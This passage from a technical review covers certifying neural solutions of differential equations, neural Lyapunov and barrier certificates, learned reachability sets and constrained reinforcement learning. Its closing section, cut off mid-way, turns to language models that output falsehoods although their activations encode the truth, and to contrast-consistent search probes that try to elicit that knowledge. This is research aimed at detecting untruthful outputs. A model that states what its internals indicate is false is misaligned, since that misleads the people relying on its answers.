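- $Y$ bounds the size of $A\,F(1.4)$, the suggested correction. Here $Y=0.0143$.
- $Z_1$ bounds the size of $1-A\,F'(1.4)$, the amount by which $A$ misses being an exact inverse. Here $Z_1=0$.
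- $Z_2$ bounds how fast $A\,F'(x)$ changes as $x$ moves away from the guess. Here $Z_2=2/2.8\approx0.714$.

If some distance $r$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12Z_2r^2-(1-Z_1)r+Y<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad Z_1+Z_2r<1,$$

then exactly one true solution lies within $r$ of the guess. Here the first inequality holds once $r$ exceeds 0.01436, so there is a root within about 0.0144 of 1.4. The actual distance to $\sqrt2$ is 0.01421. The second inequality holds for every $r$ below 1.4, so there is no other root between 0 and 2.8.

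The proof uses the map $T(x)=x-F(x)/2.8$, which leaves a point unchanged only if that point is a root. For $r=0.0144$, the map sends the interval from 1.3856 to 1.4144 into itself and reduces the distance between any two points in the interval by a factor of at least 97. Applying the map repeatedly shrinks the interval towards a single point, which must be a root.

A small residual does not by itself prove that a solution exists. The equation $x^2+0.0001=0$ has no real solution, yet the guess 0.01 has a residual of 0.0002, 200 times smaller than in the first example. The slope at that guess is 0.02, so $Y=0.01$ and $Z_2=100$. The first expression becomes $50r^2-r+0.01$, which is positive for every $r$, so the theorem correctly does not guarantee a solution.

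For a differential equation, the unknown $x$ is a function and $F$ gives its residual. The derivative of $F$ is the linearised equation, which describes how the residual responds to a small change in the function. A computer typically represents $A$ by a large matrix and a simple formula for the fine detail that the matrix leaves out. *On the potential lack of response in a model of second-harmonic generation* (2026) explains that the candidate and $A$ may both be approximate, because checking the inequality shows whether they are accurate enough. Unlike the stability estimates discussed earlier, which start from a solution known to exist, this theorem also proves that a solution exists.

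The size of $A$ determines how small the residual must be. If $Z_1=0$ and the derivative changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the first inequality has a solution when

$$|F|<\frac{1}{2K|A|^2}.$$

With $K=1$ and $|A|=10{,}000$, the residual must be below $5\times10^{-9}$, far smaller than ordinary PINN training achieves.

### Bounding the residual between the samples

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation by a range that is certain to contain it. The software rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding errors cannot spoil the result. Take the false solution of the decay equation from the discussion of collocation points,

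$$u(t)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(200(t-0.05)\bigr),$$

whose loss at ten evenly spaced points was $6.8\times10^{-14}$. As $t$ runs from 0 to 0.1, the tanh stays between $-1$ and 1, so $u$ lies between 0 and 1. Its slope, $-100(1-\tanh^2)$, lies between $-100$ and 0. Adding the ranges puts the residual $u'+u$ between $-100$ and 1. Its true minimum is about $-99.5$, so this short calculation exposes a violation that all ten points missed.

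The ranges are often too wide because interval arithmetic ignores the relationship between quantities that depend on the same input. For $t(1-t)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, it multiplies the ranges of $t$ and $1-t$, both 0 to 1, and gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the interval into ten equal pieces improves the bound to 0.3. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) uses 10,000 pieces to bound the residual of a PINN trained at 50 points on a one-dimensional problem.

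Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, reduced the overestimation with ∂-CROWN, a method that uses straight lines as bounds instead of constants. For $t-t$, when $t$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from $-1$ to 1, while lines in $t$ cancel exactly to give 0.

1. Enclose the input of every tanh unit between two linear functions of the network's input. An existing method for verifying image classifiers, called CROWN, does this.
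2. Enclose the slopes of the tanh units in the same way. By the chain rule, the network's derivative is a product of these slopes and the weights, so the lines combine into linear bounds on the derivative. A similar step gives the second derivative.
3. Combine the bounds according to the equation. For a product such as $u\,u_x$, use the fact that if $a\ge a_L$ and $b\ge b_L$, then $(a-a_L)(b-b_L)\ge0$. Hence $ab\ge a_Lb+b_La-a_Lb_L$, which is linear in $a$ and $b$. Similar inequalities give the other bounds.
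4. Find the piece of the region where the certified bound is furthest from the extremes found by sampling, split it, and repeat.

On Burgers' equation, with 10,000 seconds of computing, this method gave a bound of 13 on the largest squared residual. Plain interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2,780 in the same time, despite using about 40 times as many splits.

Eiras and colleagues then ran ∂-CROWN for much longer on four trained networks, using two million splits for each. The diffusion–sorption equation in the table describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while soil absorbs some of it.

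| Equation | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In a million samples | Certified bound | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The diffusion–sorption network shows why a certificate is useful. A user who tested 10,000 random points would have concluded that its squared residual never rose much above 0.001, and would have missed a narrow region where it reached about 21. For diffusion–sorption and Allen–Cahn, the certified bound was within about 1% of the largest sampled value. For Burgers and Schrödinger, it was six to seven times higher, so the true maximum could be anywhere between the two.

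Certifying the residuals of the first three networks took days on a laptop, although each network had trained in under half an hour. Checking the initial and boundary conditions took at most 40 minutes. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) covers networks that map a problem's data, such as its initial values, to a solution. It bounds the largest residual to within about 0.001 in less than ten minutes per run. This is much faster, but the networks and problems differ, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

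Eiras and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee about the error. The Allen–Cahn network had a certified squared residual of nearly 11, yet its average error against a conventional solver was 0.008, so a large residual in a small region can be harmless.

### From a residual to an error bound

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, bound the error of a trained network for ordinary differential equations $x'=f(t,x)$. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit change in $x$, and the residual at time $s$ is at most $\delta(s)$. Then

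$$|e(t)|\;\le\;e^{Lt}\,|e(0)|+\int_0^te^{L(t-s)}\,\delta(s)\,ds.$$

This is an a posteriori bound, meaning it applies to a finished network and uses that network's own residual. It has the same form as the earlier estimate for $u'=au$, with $L$ in place of $a$ and a residual limit that can vary over time.

The constant $L$ measures how strongly $f$ responds to a change in $x$, not whether errors grow or shrink. For $x'=-2x$ it is 2, so the bound treats errors as growing when they actually decay. For linear equations, Hillebrecht and Unger therefore use the true rate, which is $-2$ here. At time 2, a constant residual then contributes 0.49 times its size to the bound, instead of 26.8 times. For a small network trained on this equation, the improved bound was only slightly above the actual error.

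They also tested a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, a nonlinear problem that they divided into 50 short time intervals. The bound stayed above the error throughout, and most of the bound came from mismatched starting values at each interval. In practice, they propose estimating $L$ from the collocation points, but warn that too few points can make the estimate too low and invalidate the bound. A bound that relies on a sampled estimate of $L$ is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

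A second paper under the same main title, *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022), extends the method to partial differential equations. The user must know constants $M$ and $\omega$ such that a disturbance grows by a factor of at most $Me^{\omega t}$. For a two-dimensional transport equation, the bound was of the same order of magnitude as the error, even at times twice as late as those in training. For a Navier–Stokes flow with a known solution, the bound was about 100 times the error. It was also not rigorous, because the network conserved the fluid's volume only approximately.

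The Klein–Gordon equation, which describes waves in quantum field theory, shows how much the norm matters. When the error was measured by the average squared size of the wave and its velocity, the bound initially overestimated it by a factor of about 100. This was mainly because of the constant $M$, which Hillebrecht and Unger estimated at 164 by simulating random disturbances. Simulations like these can only prove that $M$ is at least that large, so a bound based on them is an estimate rather than a certificate. In a norm based on the wave's energy, theory gives $M=1$, and the bound exceeded the error by less than 10%.

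Finding these constants is harder on complicated shapes. Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, compute them from a series of finer and finer numerical models and test the resulting bound on slow viscous flow around a cylinder. The bound held in their tests, but their theorem concerns the limit of infinitely fine models, so a constant taken from one model needs its own error bound before the certificate is complete.

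In *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) focus on calculating the integral of the squared residual rigorously. They divide the region into small boxes, evaluate the residual at the centre of each, and use bounds on the network's derivatives to calculate the most it can change between the centre and the edge. Combined with stability estimates for the heat and wave equations, this gives an upper bound on the error. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

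They argue that the check has to come after training. For some optimisation problems, no algorithm can reliably get closer than a certain distance to the best answer when its input is only approximate, as numbers in a computer usually are. A theorem about the network with the lowest loss therefore does not guarantee the accuracy of the network that an optimiser returns.

The sign of the residual can also give an error bound. For the decay equation, a function that starts at 1 and satisfies $v'+v\le0$ everywhere never rises above the true solution. The line $1-t$ has residual $-t$, so it is a lower bound, and the curve $1-t+t^2/2$ has residual $t^2/2$, so it is an upper bound. At $t=0.5$ they place the solution between 0.5 and 0.625, and the true value is 0.607. *Learn and Verify* (2026) trains PINNs to produce such bounds for ordinary differential equations, then checks the inequalities with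 interval arithmetic. A successful check proves that a solution exists between the two functions.

### Candidate singularities in fluids

Proofs of this kind are especially valuable when nobody knows whether a solution exists. Mathematicians who study fluids ask whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or blow-up, in which its velocity or gradient becomes infinite in finite time. A simulation cannot follow a flow all the way to a singularity, so researchers often look for a flow that keeps the same shape while it shrinks.

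Burgers' equation without viscosity shows the idea. Suppose the blow-up happens at time 1, and write

$$u(x,t)=(1-t)^\lambda\,U(y),\qquad y=\frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}.$$

Substituting this into $u_t+u\,u_x=0$ removes time from the equation and leaves

$$-\lambda U+\bigl((1+\lambda)y+U\bigr)U'=0.$$

One smooth solution has $\lambda=1/2$ and satisfies $y=-U-U^3$. Its slope at the centre is $-1$, so the slope of $u$ there is $-1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1. For harder equations, a PINN can search for the shape $U$ and the number $\lambda$ together. The zero function also satisfies the equation above, so the designer has to add conditions that exclude it.

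Wang, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic self-similar blow-up profile for three-dimensional axisymmetric Euler equations*, found such a shape for a fluid without viscosity next to a solid boundary. According to *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, the 2022 paper's accuracy of about $10^{-3}$ for the closely related Boussinesq equations was not enough for a proof. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that blow-up occurs in this setting, using a profile they had computed by other numerical means. According to the abstract of a talk about the proof on the University of Cambridge website, they showed that a flow starting near the approximate profile stays near it after rescaling, and used a computer-assisted proof to control part of the linearised equation.

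*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* reduced the residuals much further, partly so that others could use the results in proofs. The researchers built the expected symmetries and decay into their networks, which had at most tens of thousands of parameters. They trained the networks with an optimiser that uses detailed information about the curvature of the loss. For some solutions, they then trained a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

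| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual on a dense grid, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos, a one-dimensional model of fluid motion | Stable and first unstable | $10^{-13}$ |
| The same | Second unstable | $10^{-7}$ |
| Flow through a porous material | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq, with a boundary | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

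A residual of $10^{-13}$ is close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), reached that level in more cases and numerically confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous material.

These residuals are still maxima over a grid, so a proof would have to bound them between the grid points too. It would also need an approximate inverse of the linearised equation, with a bound on its size. A solution's instability in time does not by itself rule out a proof, because the Newton–Kantorovich theorem requires an inverse but does not require disturbances to die away. The researchers judged their best solutions to the one-dimensional model accurate enough for a proof, which they listed as in preparation. They noted that the accuracy required varies by problem.

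Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, used a PINN to search for a blow-up profile in a fluid without viscosity or boundaries, and took a candidate one step further towards a proof. Training failed whenever they imposed a symmetry common in earlier work. With a better optimiser, the mean squared residual fell from about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-10}$.

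Ganeshram and colleagues then converted the network into piecewise polynomials, which are easier to differentiate and bound exactly, and applied interval arithmetic. The certified residual was of order $10^{-5}$ in the squared norm and $10^{-3}$ at its largest. The theorem does not yet apply, so there is no proof that an exact blow-up solution lies near the approximate profile. The researchers still have to certify many constants in their stability argument and show that disturbances of the profile remain under control, and they expect that some of the estimates may need refinement.

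The guarantee comes from the interval calculation, which applies to the polynomials obtained by conversion and would be equally valid if a conventional solver or a lucky guess had produced them. The PINN supplied a candidate good enough to check.

### The equation as written

A proof covers only the equation and side conditions entered into the checking program. The Bratu problem, the earlier model of a heated slab, has a cool solution and a hot one, and the Newton–Kantorovich theorem can certify either, given an accurate enough approximation to it. An engineer who wants the temperature of a slab that started cold could therefore receive a valid proof for the hot solution. To rule this out, the engineer would have to express the cold start as another mathematical condition, such as an upper limit on the temperature, and check that too.

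The equation may also be a poor description of the system. If the engineer enters the wrong conductivity for the slab, the proof is still correct, but for a slab of a different material. Likewise, a proof of blow-up in a fluid without viscosity would not show that water, which has viscosity, can reach an infinite velocity. Comparing the certified solution with measurements can reveal such a mismatch, but a tighter bound on the residual cannot.

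## Does the same gap appear when the residual encodes a safety condition?

Control engineers often want a system to satisfy an inequality rather than an equation. For example, a drone should return to its hovering position after a gust of wind, and a car should never collide with another. Engineers can train networks to help guarantee such behaviour much as they train a PINN, by penalising violations of the inequality at sampled states.

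### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines how it will move, such as its positions and velocities. Write its motion as $x'=f(x)$, where $f$ already includes the controller's response. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system settles at a resting point, here $x=0$. It must satisfy $V(0)=0$ and, at every other state in some region,

$$V(x)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0.$$

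The product $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. $V$ behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. For $x'=-x$, we can take $V=x^2$, which changes at the rate $-2x^2$.

These conditions do not stop the system from leaving the region where they hold. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) therefore certifies only starting states in a set $\{V\le\beta\}$ that lies inside the region. The system cannot leave such a set, because $V$ would have to rise, which the conditions rule out.

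A barrier function $B$ proves that the system never reaches a forbidden state. In its simplest form, $B$ is positive at every starting state and negative at every forbidden one, and

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x)\ge0$$

at every state. Since $B$ starts positive and cannot fall, the system never gets to a state where $B$ is negative.

To train a Lyapunov function, Chang and colleagues minimise a loss that they call the Lyapunov risk:

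$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,-V(x_i)\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\nabla V(x_i)\cdot f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]+V(0)^2.$$

A similar loss for a barrier function adds three averages: $\max(0,-B)$ over sampled starting states, $\max(0,B)$ over sampled forbidden states, and $\max(0,-\nabla B\cdot f)$ over samples from the whole region. Each maximum is zero where its condition holds and grows with the violation.

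Many functions can satisfy these conditions. For $x'=-x$, the functions $x^2$, $7x^2$ and $x^4$ are all Lyapunov functions. The engineer can use any function that meets the conditions at every state, because each one provides the proof, whereas a PINN has to find the one intended solution. Poor optimisation is also harmless if someone checks the result, because a failed run only leaves the engineer without a proof. The engineer can still list the wrong forbidden states, but the main danger is that the function violates a condition at a state nobody sampled.

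### A false barrier with zero loss

Suppose a system moves along the interval from 0 to 1 at constant speed, $x'=1$. It starts somewhere between 0 and 0.3, and the states from 0.8 to 1 are forbidden. Every trajectory reaches a forbidden state, so no valid barrier function exists.

Suppose the condition points are $0, 0.01, 0.02, \dots, 1$, and a network learns a smooth function $B$ that equals 1 up to $x=0.502$, drops to $-1$ by $x=0.507$ and stays there. $B$ has the right sign at every sampled starting and forbidden state and zero slope at all 101 condition points, so the loss is exactly zero. Yet every trajectory that starts where $B$ is positive leaves that region before it reaches $x=0.507$.

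The average of $\max(0,-B')$ over the whole interval is 2, because $B$ falls by 2 in total. A narrower drop would have the same average but be harder to find. At the current width, 100 fresh random points would all miss the drop about 61% of the time.

The decay equation had a similar false solution, which dropped to zero before the first collocation point. A PINN with a narrow error may still be accurate elsewhere, but a barrier function with one gap may prove nothing. In this example, every trajectory passes through the gap. A small violation spread over the region is less serious. If $B$ never falls faster than 0.001 per unit of time, a system that starts at $B=1$ avoids the forbidden states for at least 1,000 units.

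### Searching for counterexamples

Chang and colleagues train the controller together with the Lyapunov function. They use a solver to search the whole region for violations, including the points between samples.

1. Draw random states, 500 or 1,000 in their experiments. Start with a standard linear controller, designed for small movements around the resting point.
2. Adjust the network and the controller by gradient descent to reduce the Lyapunov risk at these states.
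3. Ask the solver for a state where $V\le0$ or $\nabla V\cdot f\ge0$.
4. If it finds one, add it to the training states and return to step 2. If none exists, stop.

The solver, dReal, works with ranges of real numbers rather than individual points. It is always correct when it concludes that no counterexample exists, but a counterexample it returns may be a state that only comes close to violating the conditions. Training on such a state is unnecessary but harmless.

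In the barrier example, such a solver would find a state between 0.502 and 0.507. Further training might move the drop to another gap, where the solver would find it too. The loop would never produce a certificate, which is correct because no barrier exists.

Counterexamples do not help if the loss is zero at them. The zero function $V=0$ is not a Lyapunov function, which must be positive, but it has zero Lyapunov risk at every state, including every counterexample, because $\max(0,0)=0$. To enlarge the certified region, Chang and colleagues can add a term that rewards larger values of $V$, which also pushes training away from the zero function.

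The method worked on several small but difficult control problems. For a pendulum balanced upright, it found a Lyapunov function valid for all states within a distance of 6 from the resting point. An older method based on polynomials certified only an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide. Across the experiments, the certified regions were 300% to 600% larger than those of the standard linear controller.

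The systems in Chang and colleagues' main results had two to six state variables. The solver took about 760 times as long for a two-link robot with four variables as for the pendulum, which has two. For that robot and for a six-variable model of a hovering aircraft, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in the solver, so those certificates are weaker. The check also leaves out a small ball around the resting point, so it shows that the system comes close to that point, but not that it settles exactly there.

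*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that checking is still the main difficulty. Solvers like dReal do not scale well, and simple interval bounds are often too loose to be useful on large regions. Its method divides the region into boxes and uses bounds on the network's higher derivatives to settle each box sooner. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds, the idea behind ∂-CROWN, to barrier functions. For ReLU networks, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so its algorithm can refute a false barrier as well as confirm a valid one.

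Another approach changes the training loss so that no later check is necessary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) evaluates the conditions over whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier is valid by construction once training converges. In the earlier example, a loss for the set from 0.50 to 0.51 would have to account for the drop inside it. On most benchmarks, training converged in a few passes, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, often needed many cycles of up to 1,000 passes each.

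Engineers can also divide a large system into parts. For a line of vehicles driving in mixed traffic, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) cut the checking time from 236 to 61 seconds by reusing controllers and certificates for parts that had not changed. This helps only when the system can be divided this way.

### Learning which states are safe

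Reachability analysis computes which states are safe, instead of looking for a proof about chosen starting states. It begins with a margin $l(x)$, which is positive outside the forbidden set and zero or negative inside it. For two aircraft, the margin can be the distance between them minus the distance that counts as a collision.

The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that will occur between time $t$ and a final time $T$ if the controller does its best and a disturbance, such as wind or a hostile pursuer, does its worst. A state is safe if its value is positive. The value satisfies a relative of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation discussed earlier,

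$$\min\bigl\{G,\;l(x)-V\bigr\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

where

$$G=V_t+\max_u\min_d\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

is the rate at which $V$ changes when the controller chooses the best action $u$ and the disturbance $d$ is the worst possible. Conventional solvers compute $V$ on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables.

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a network trained like a PINN. Their loss is

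$$\bigl|V(x,T)-l(x)\bigr|+\lambda\,\bigl|\min\{G,\;l(x)-V\}\bigr|,$$

with the first term computed at the final time and the second at random states and times. They first train the network on the final condition alone, and then move gradually to earlier times, much like the curricula used for the convection equation. The network uses sine functions instead of tanh because the controller needs accurate slopes of $V$. In their comparison, networks with tanh, ReLU or sigmoid functions had errors about ten times as large.

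DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training on a problem with three state variables and a known solution, in which one aircraft chases another. Training took 20 hours for a nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders. In that problem, the network identified states from which the pursuer could force the two evaders to collide, even though those states looked safe when Bansal and Tomlin considered each pair of aircraft separately. They confirmed an example by simulation.

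Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the method gives no theoretical safety guarantee. The average error also combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. Classifying a safe state as unsafe makes the controller too cautious, but classifying an unsafe state as safe can cause a crash. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) show in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that conventional solvers can also classify unsafe states as safe if they ignore the error from using a grid.

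### Correcting the safe set after training

A claim that a state is safe is easier to test than a claim about an unknown solution, because one can simulate what happens from that state. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) shrink the learned safe set until their simulations produce no more failures.

1. Draw $N$ random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round there is no threshold.
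2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any simulation enters the forbidden set, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among those starting states, and return to step 1.
4. If none does, accept all states above the threshold as safe.

Suppose the procedure stops and

$$N\ge\frac2\epsilon\Bigl(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Bigr).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the accepted set is unsafe. Lin and Bansal chose $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, which requires 75,683 simulations in each round. Lowering $\beta$ adds relatively few simulations, because $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm, but dividing $\epsilon$ by ten requires ten times as many.

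The procedure was first tested on a simulated car that had to avoid a circle, using a network deliberately trained for only 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. The procedure raised the threshold from zero to 0.3728. In a separate test of a million accepted states, three were failures. For a fully trained network, the threshold was $-0.0016$, which means the network's safe set had been slightly too small and the correction enlarged it.

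With three cars and nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set, and five of a million accepted states failed. Using one threshold for the whole region rejects safe states unnecessarily if the errors are concentrated in a small part of it. On the poorly trained network, Lin and Bansal used a second network to sort states by expected error and corrected each group separately, which increased the volume of the accepted set by 35%.

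The guarantee covers an average over starting states drawn uniformly from the accepted set. It allows one state in a thousand to be unsafe and does not specify where those states are. If a vehicle usually starts where unsafe states are concentrated, it may fail much more often than the bound suggests. The simulations used an exact model of the cars with no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to later work.

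### Training for cautious errors

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training loss so that errors are more likely to be on the cautious side. If a learned function $V$ satisfies $V\le l$ and $G\ge0$ everywhere, the controller can keep $V$ from falling, whatever the disturbance does. So if $V$ starts positive, it stays positive, and so does the margin $l$, which is never below it. Thus $V$ works like a barrier function, and every state where it is positive is safe, even if $V$ does not solve the original equation.

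DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, so it does not favour such functions. ConDR builds $V\le l$ and the final condition into the form of the network,

$$V(x,t)=l(x)-(T-t)\,\operatorname{softplus}\bigl(N(x,t)\bigr),$$

where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. The main term of the loss is $\max(0,\varepsilon-G)$, with a small margin $\varepsilon$, such as 0.02, to leave room for training errors. Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of the shifted problem lies at most $\varepsilon(T-t)$ below the true value.

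They compared the two methods on classifying states in a two-aircraft chase and on preventing collisions. In the collision tests, an ordinary controller steered the vehicles until $V$ fell to zero or below, and then the learned safety controller took over.

| Measure | No safety controller | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, two aircraft | – | 1.23% | 0.06% |
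| Safe states classified as unsafe, two aircraft | – | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Collisions, three vehicles | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Collisions, one quadrotor and an obstacle | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some starting states in the collision tests may have been unsafe, so some collisions may have been unavoidable. But in the two-aircraft chase, Givens and colleagues also ran tests from states known to be safe. When the pursuer used a learned strategy, ConDR still had collisions in 7.8% of these runs and DeepReach in 9.8%. The proof requires the inequalities to hold everywhere, but the trained networks violated them at 1% to 3% of sampled states.

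### A safety equation with too many solutions

Reinforcement learning often uses a version of the safety value without a final time. In this version, $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur under the best control. If $x_u$ is the next state after action $u$, and there is no disturbance, it satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Bigl(l(x),\;\max_u V(x_u)\Bigr).$$

The equation has solutions besides the true value. Let $c$ be any number at or below the smallest value of $l$. If $V=c$ everywhere, the right side is $\min(l(x),c)=c$, so the equation holds exactly. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out the same problem for the version with a disturbance. DeepReach excludes constant solutions with its condition at the final time, but this equation has no final time.

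The constant solutions classify every state as unsafe, because the margin is zero or negative at forbidden states and $c$ must be too. No exact solution overestimates the true value. The equation requires $V(x)\le l(x)$ and, at every state, an action after which $V$ is at least as high as before. By following these actions, the controller keeps the margin at or above the starting value of $V$ forever. The true value is therefore the largest solution. This argument requires the equation to hold at every state, so a network that satisfies it only at sampled states can still overestimate or underestimate the true value.

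Classifying every state as unsafe can make collisions more common. When Givens and colleagues removed from ConDR's loss the term that discourages this, the network classified every state in the three-variable chase as unsafe. The aircraft then collided in 34.8% of runs from safe starting states, compared with 17.8% without a safety controller. This is probably because the controller steers by the slope of $V$, and the remaining loss did little to make that slope accurate.

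One way to find the true value is to start with $V=l$ and apply the right side of the equation repeatedly. Starting from a low constant fails, because the constant never changes. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this dependence on the starting point by adding a discount factor $\gamma<1$:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\min\Bigl(l(x),\;\max_u V(x_u)\Bigr).$$

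In the discounted equation, a constant $c$ at or below the smallest margin is a solution only if $l(x) = c$ at every state. More generally, the equation can have only one solution, because applying the right side to two different functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size, whereas it would leave two solutions unchanged. Fisac and colleagues used this equation to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

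Discounting can cause errors in the dangerous direction, however. Suppose a cart will crash in $n$ steps whatever the controller does. Its margin is 1 before the crash and $-1$ from then on, so its true value is $-1$ all along. The discounted equation gives

$$V=1-2\gamma^n,$$

which is positive if the crash is far enough away.

| Discount factor | Steps before the crash at which the cart first counts as safe |
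|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

Users therefore raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. This brings the discounted value closer to the true one, but each update then removes less of the remaining error. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects for the value of a fixed controller. Its method records the worst margin over a random number of steps and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what follows. One setting controls how far ahead the method looks, and another keeps the solution unique. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, it predicted safety more accurately than methods that look one step ahead.

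### Limits on average cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker condition. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner receives rewards for doing its task and costs for unsafe events, and the aim is to

$$\text{maximise }\;\mathbb E[\text{total reward}]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb E[\text{total cost}]\le d.$$

Training can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, either fixed or adjusted as a Lagrange multiplier, as described earlier. Either way, the condition applies only to the average cost.

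Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an average cost of at most 1 per trip. One controller brushes against someone on every trip, at a cost of 1 each time. Another harms no one on 999 trips out of 1,000 but has a serious collision on the other, at a cost of 1,000. Both average exactly 1, so both meet the limit. If the designer wanted to prevent serious collisions, this limit is the wrong condition, and better training won't correct it. A valid barrier function would rule out the collision on every trip its model covers.

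The average is also hard to estimate when severe events are rare. About 90% of 100-trip batches with the second controller contain no collision. The measured average is then zero, and the multiplier falls even though the true average is at the limit.

Benchmark results in *SB-TRPO* (2025) show a similar pattern on Car Circle, a simulated driving task. CPPO-PID, a method with an adaptive multiplier, was safe with probability 0.91, yet its average cost was 27 (standard deviation 55). If a safe run is one with no cost, the other 9% of runs had an average cost of about 300. Constrained Policy Optimization, which imposes an approximate cost limit on each update, was safe with probability 0.99 and had an average cost of 0.98 (standard deviation 6.63).

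Many methods also exceed the average limit during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared three ways of updating the multiplier. The classical rule responds to the accumulated violation, while PID control also responds to the violation's current size and rate of change. The paper's own method, ADRC, estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The table shows the percentage of training that violated the limit when each rule was combined with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

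| Task | Classical | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

ADRC had the fewest violations on every task, but it still broke the limit about half the time on three of them. The figures cover training, not the finished controllers, so they matter most for robots that learn in the real world. *SteinGate* (2026) also found that methods with multipliers stayed above the cost limit, and it proposes a training method that is more sensitive to rare, high costs.

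The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends multipliers for limits on expected cost but warns against treating them as a hard safety filter, such as one based on a barrier function. It adds that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training and in use.

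## Do consistency penalties make a probe or language model report the truth?

A language model learns to continue text written by people, including their mistakes, so it can output a falsehood even when its internal computations contain the information needed to answer correctly. Human graders can correct some of these errors, but only on questions they can answer themselves. Researchers have therefore tried training on conditions that true answers must satisfy, for example that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. This resembles using a PINN as a pure equation solver, since nobody supplies correct answers and the condition alone has to determine them.

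### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text).

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
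2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations $\phi_{\text{yes}}$ and $\phi_{\text{no}}$.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each $\phi_{\text{yes}}$, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
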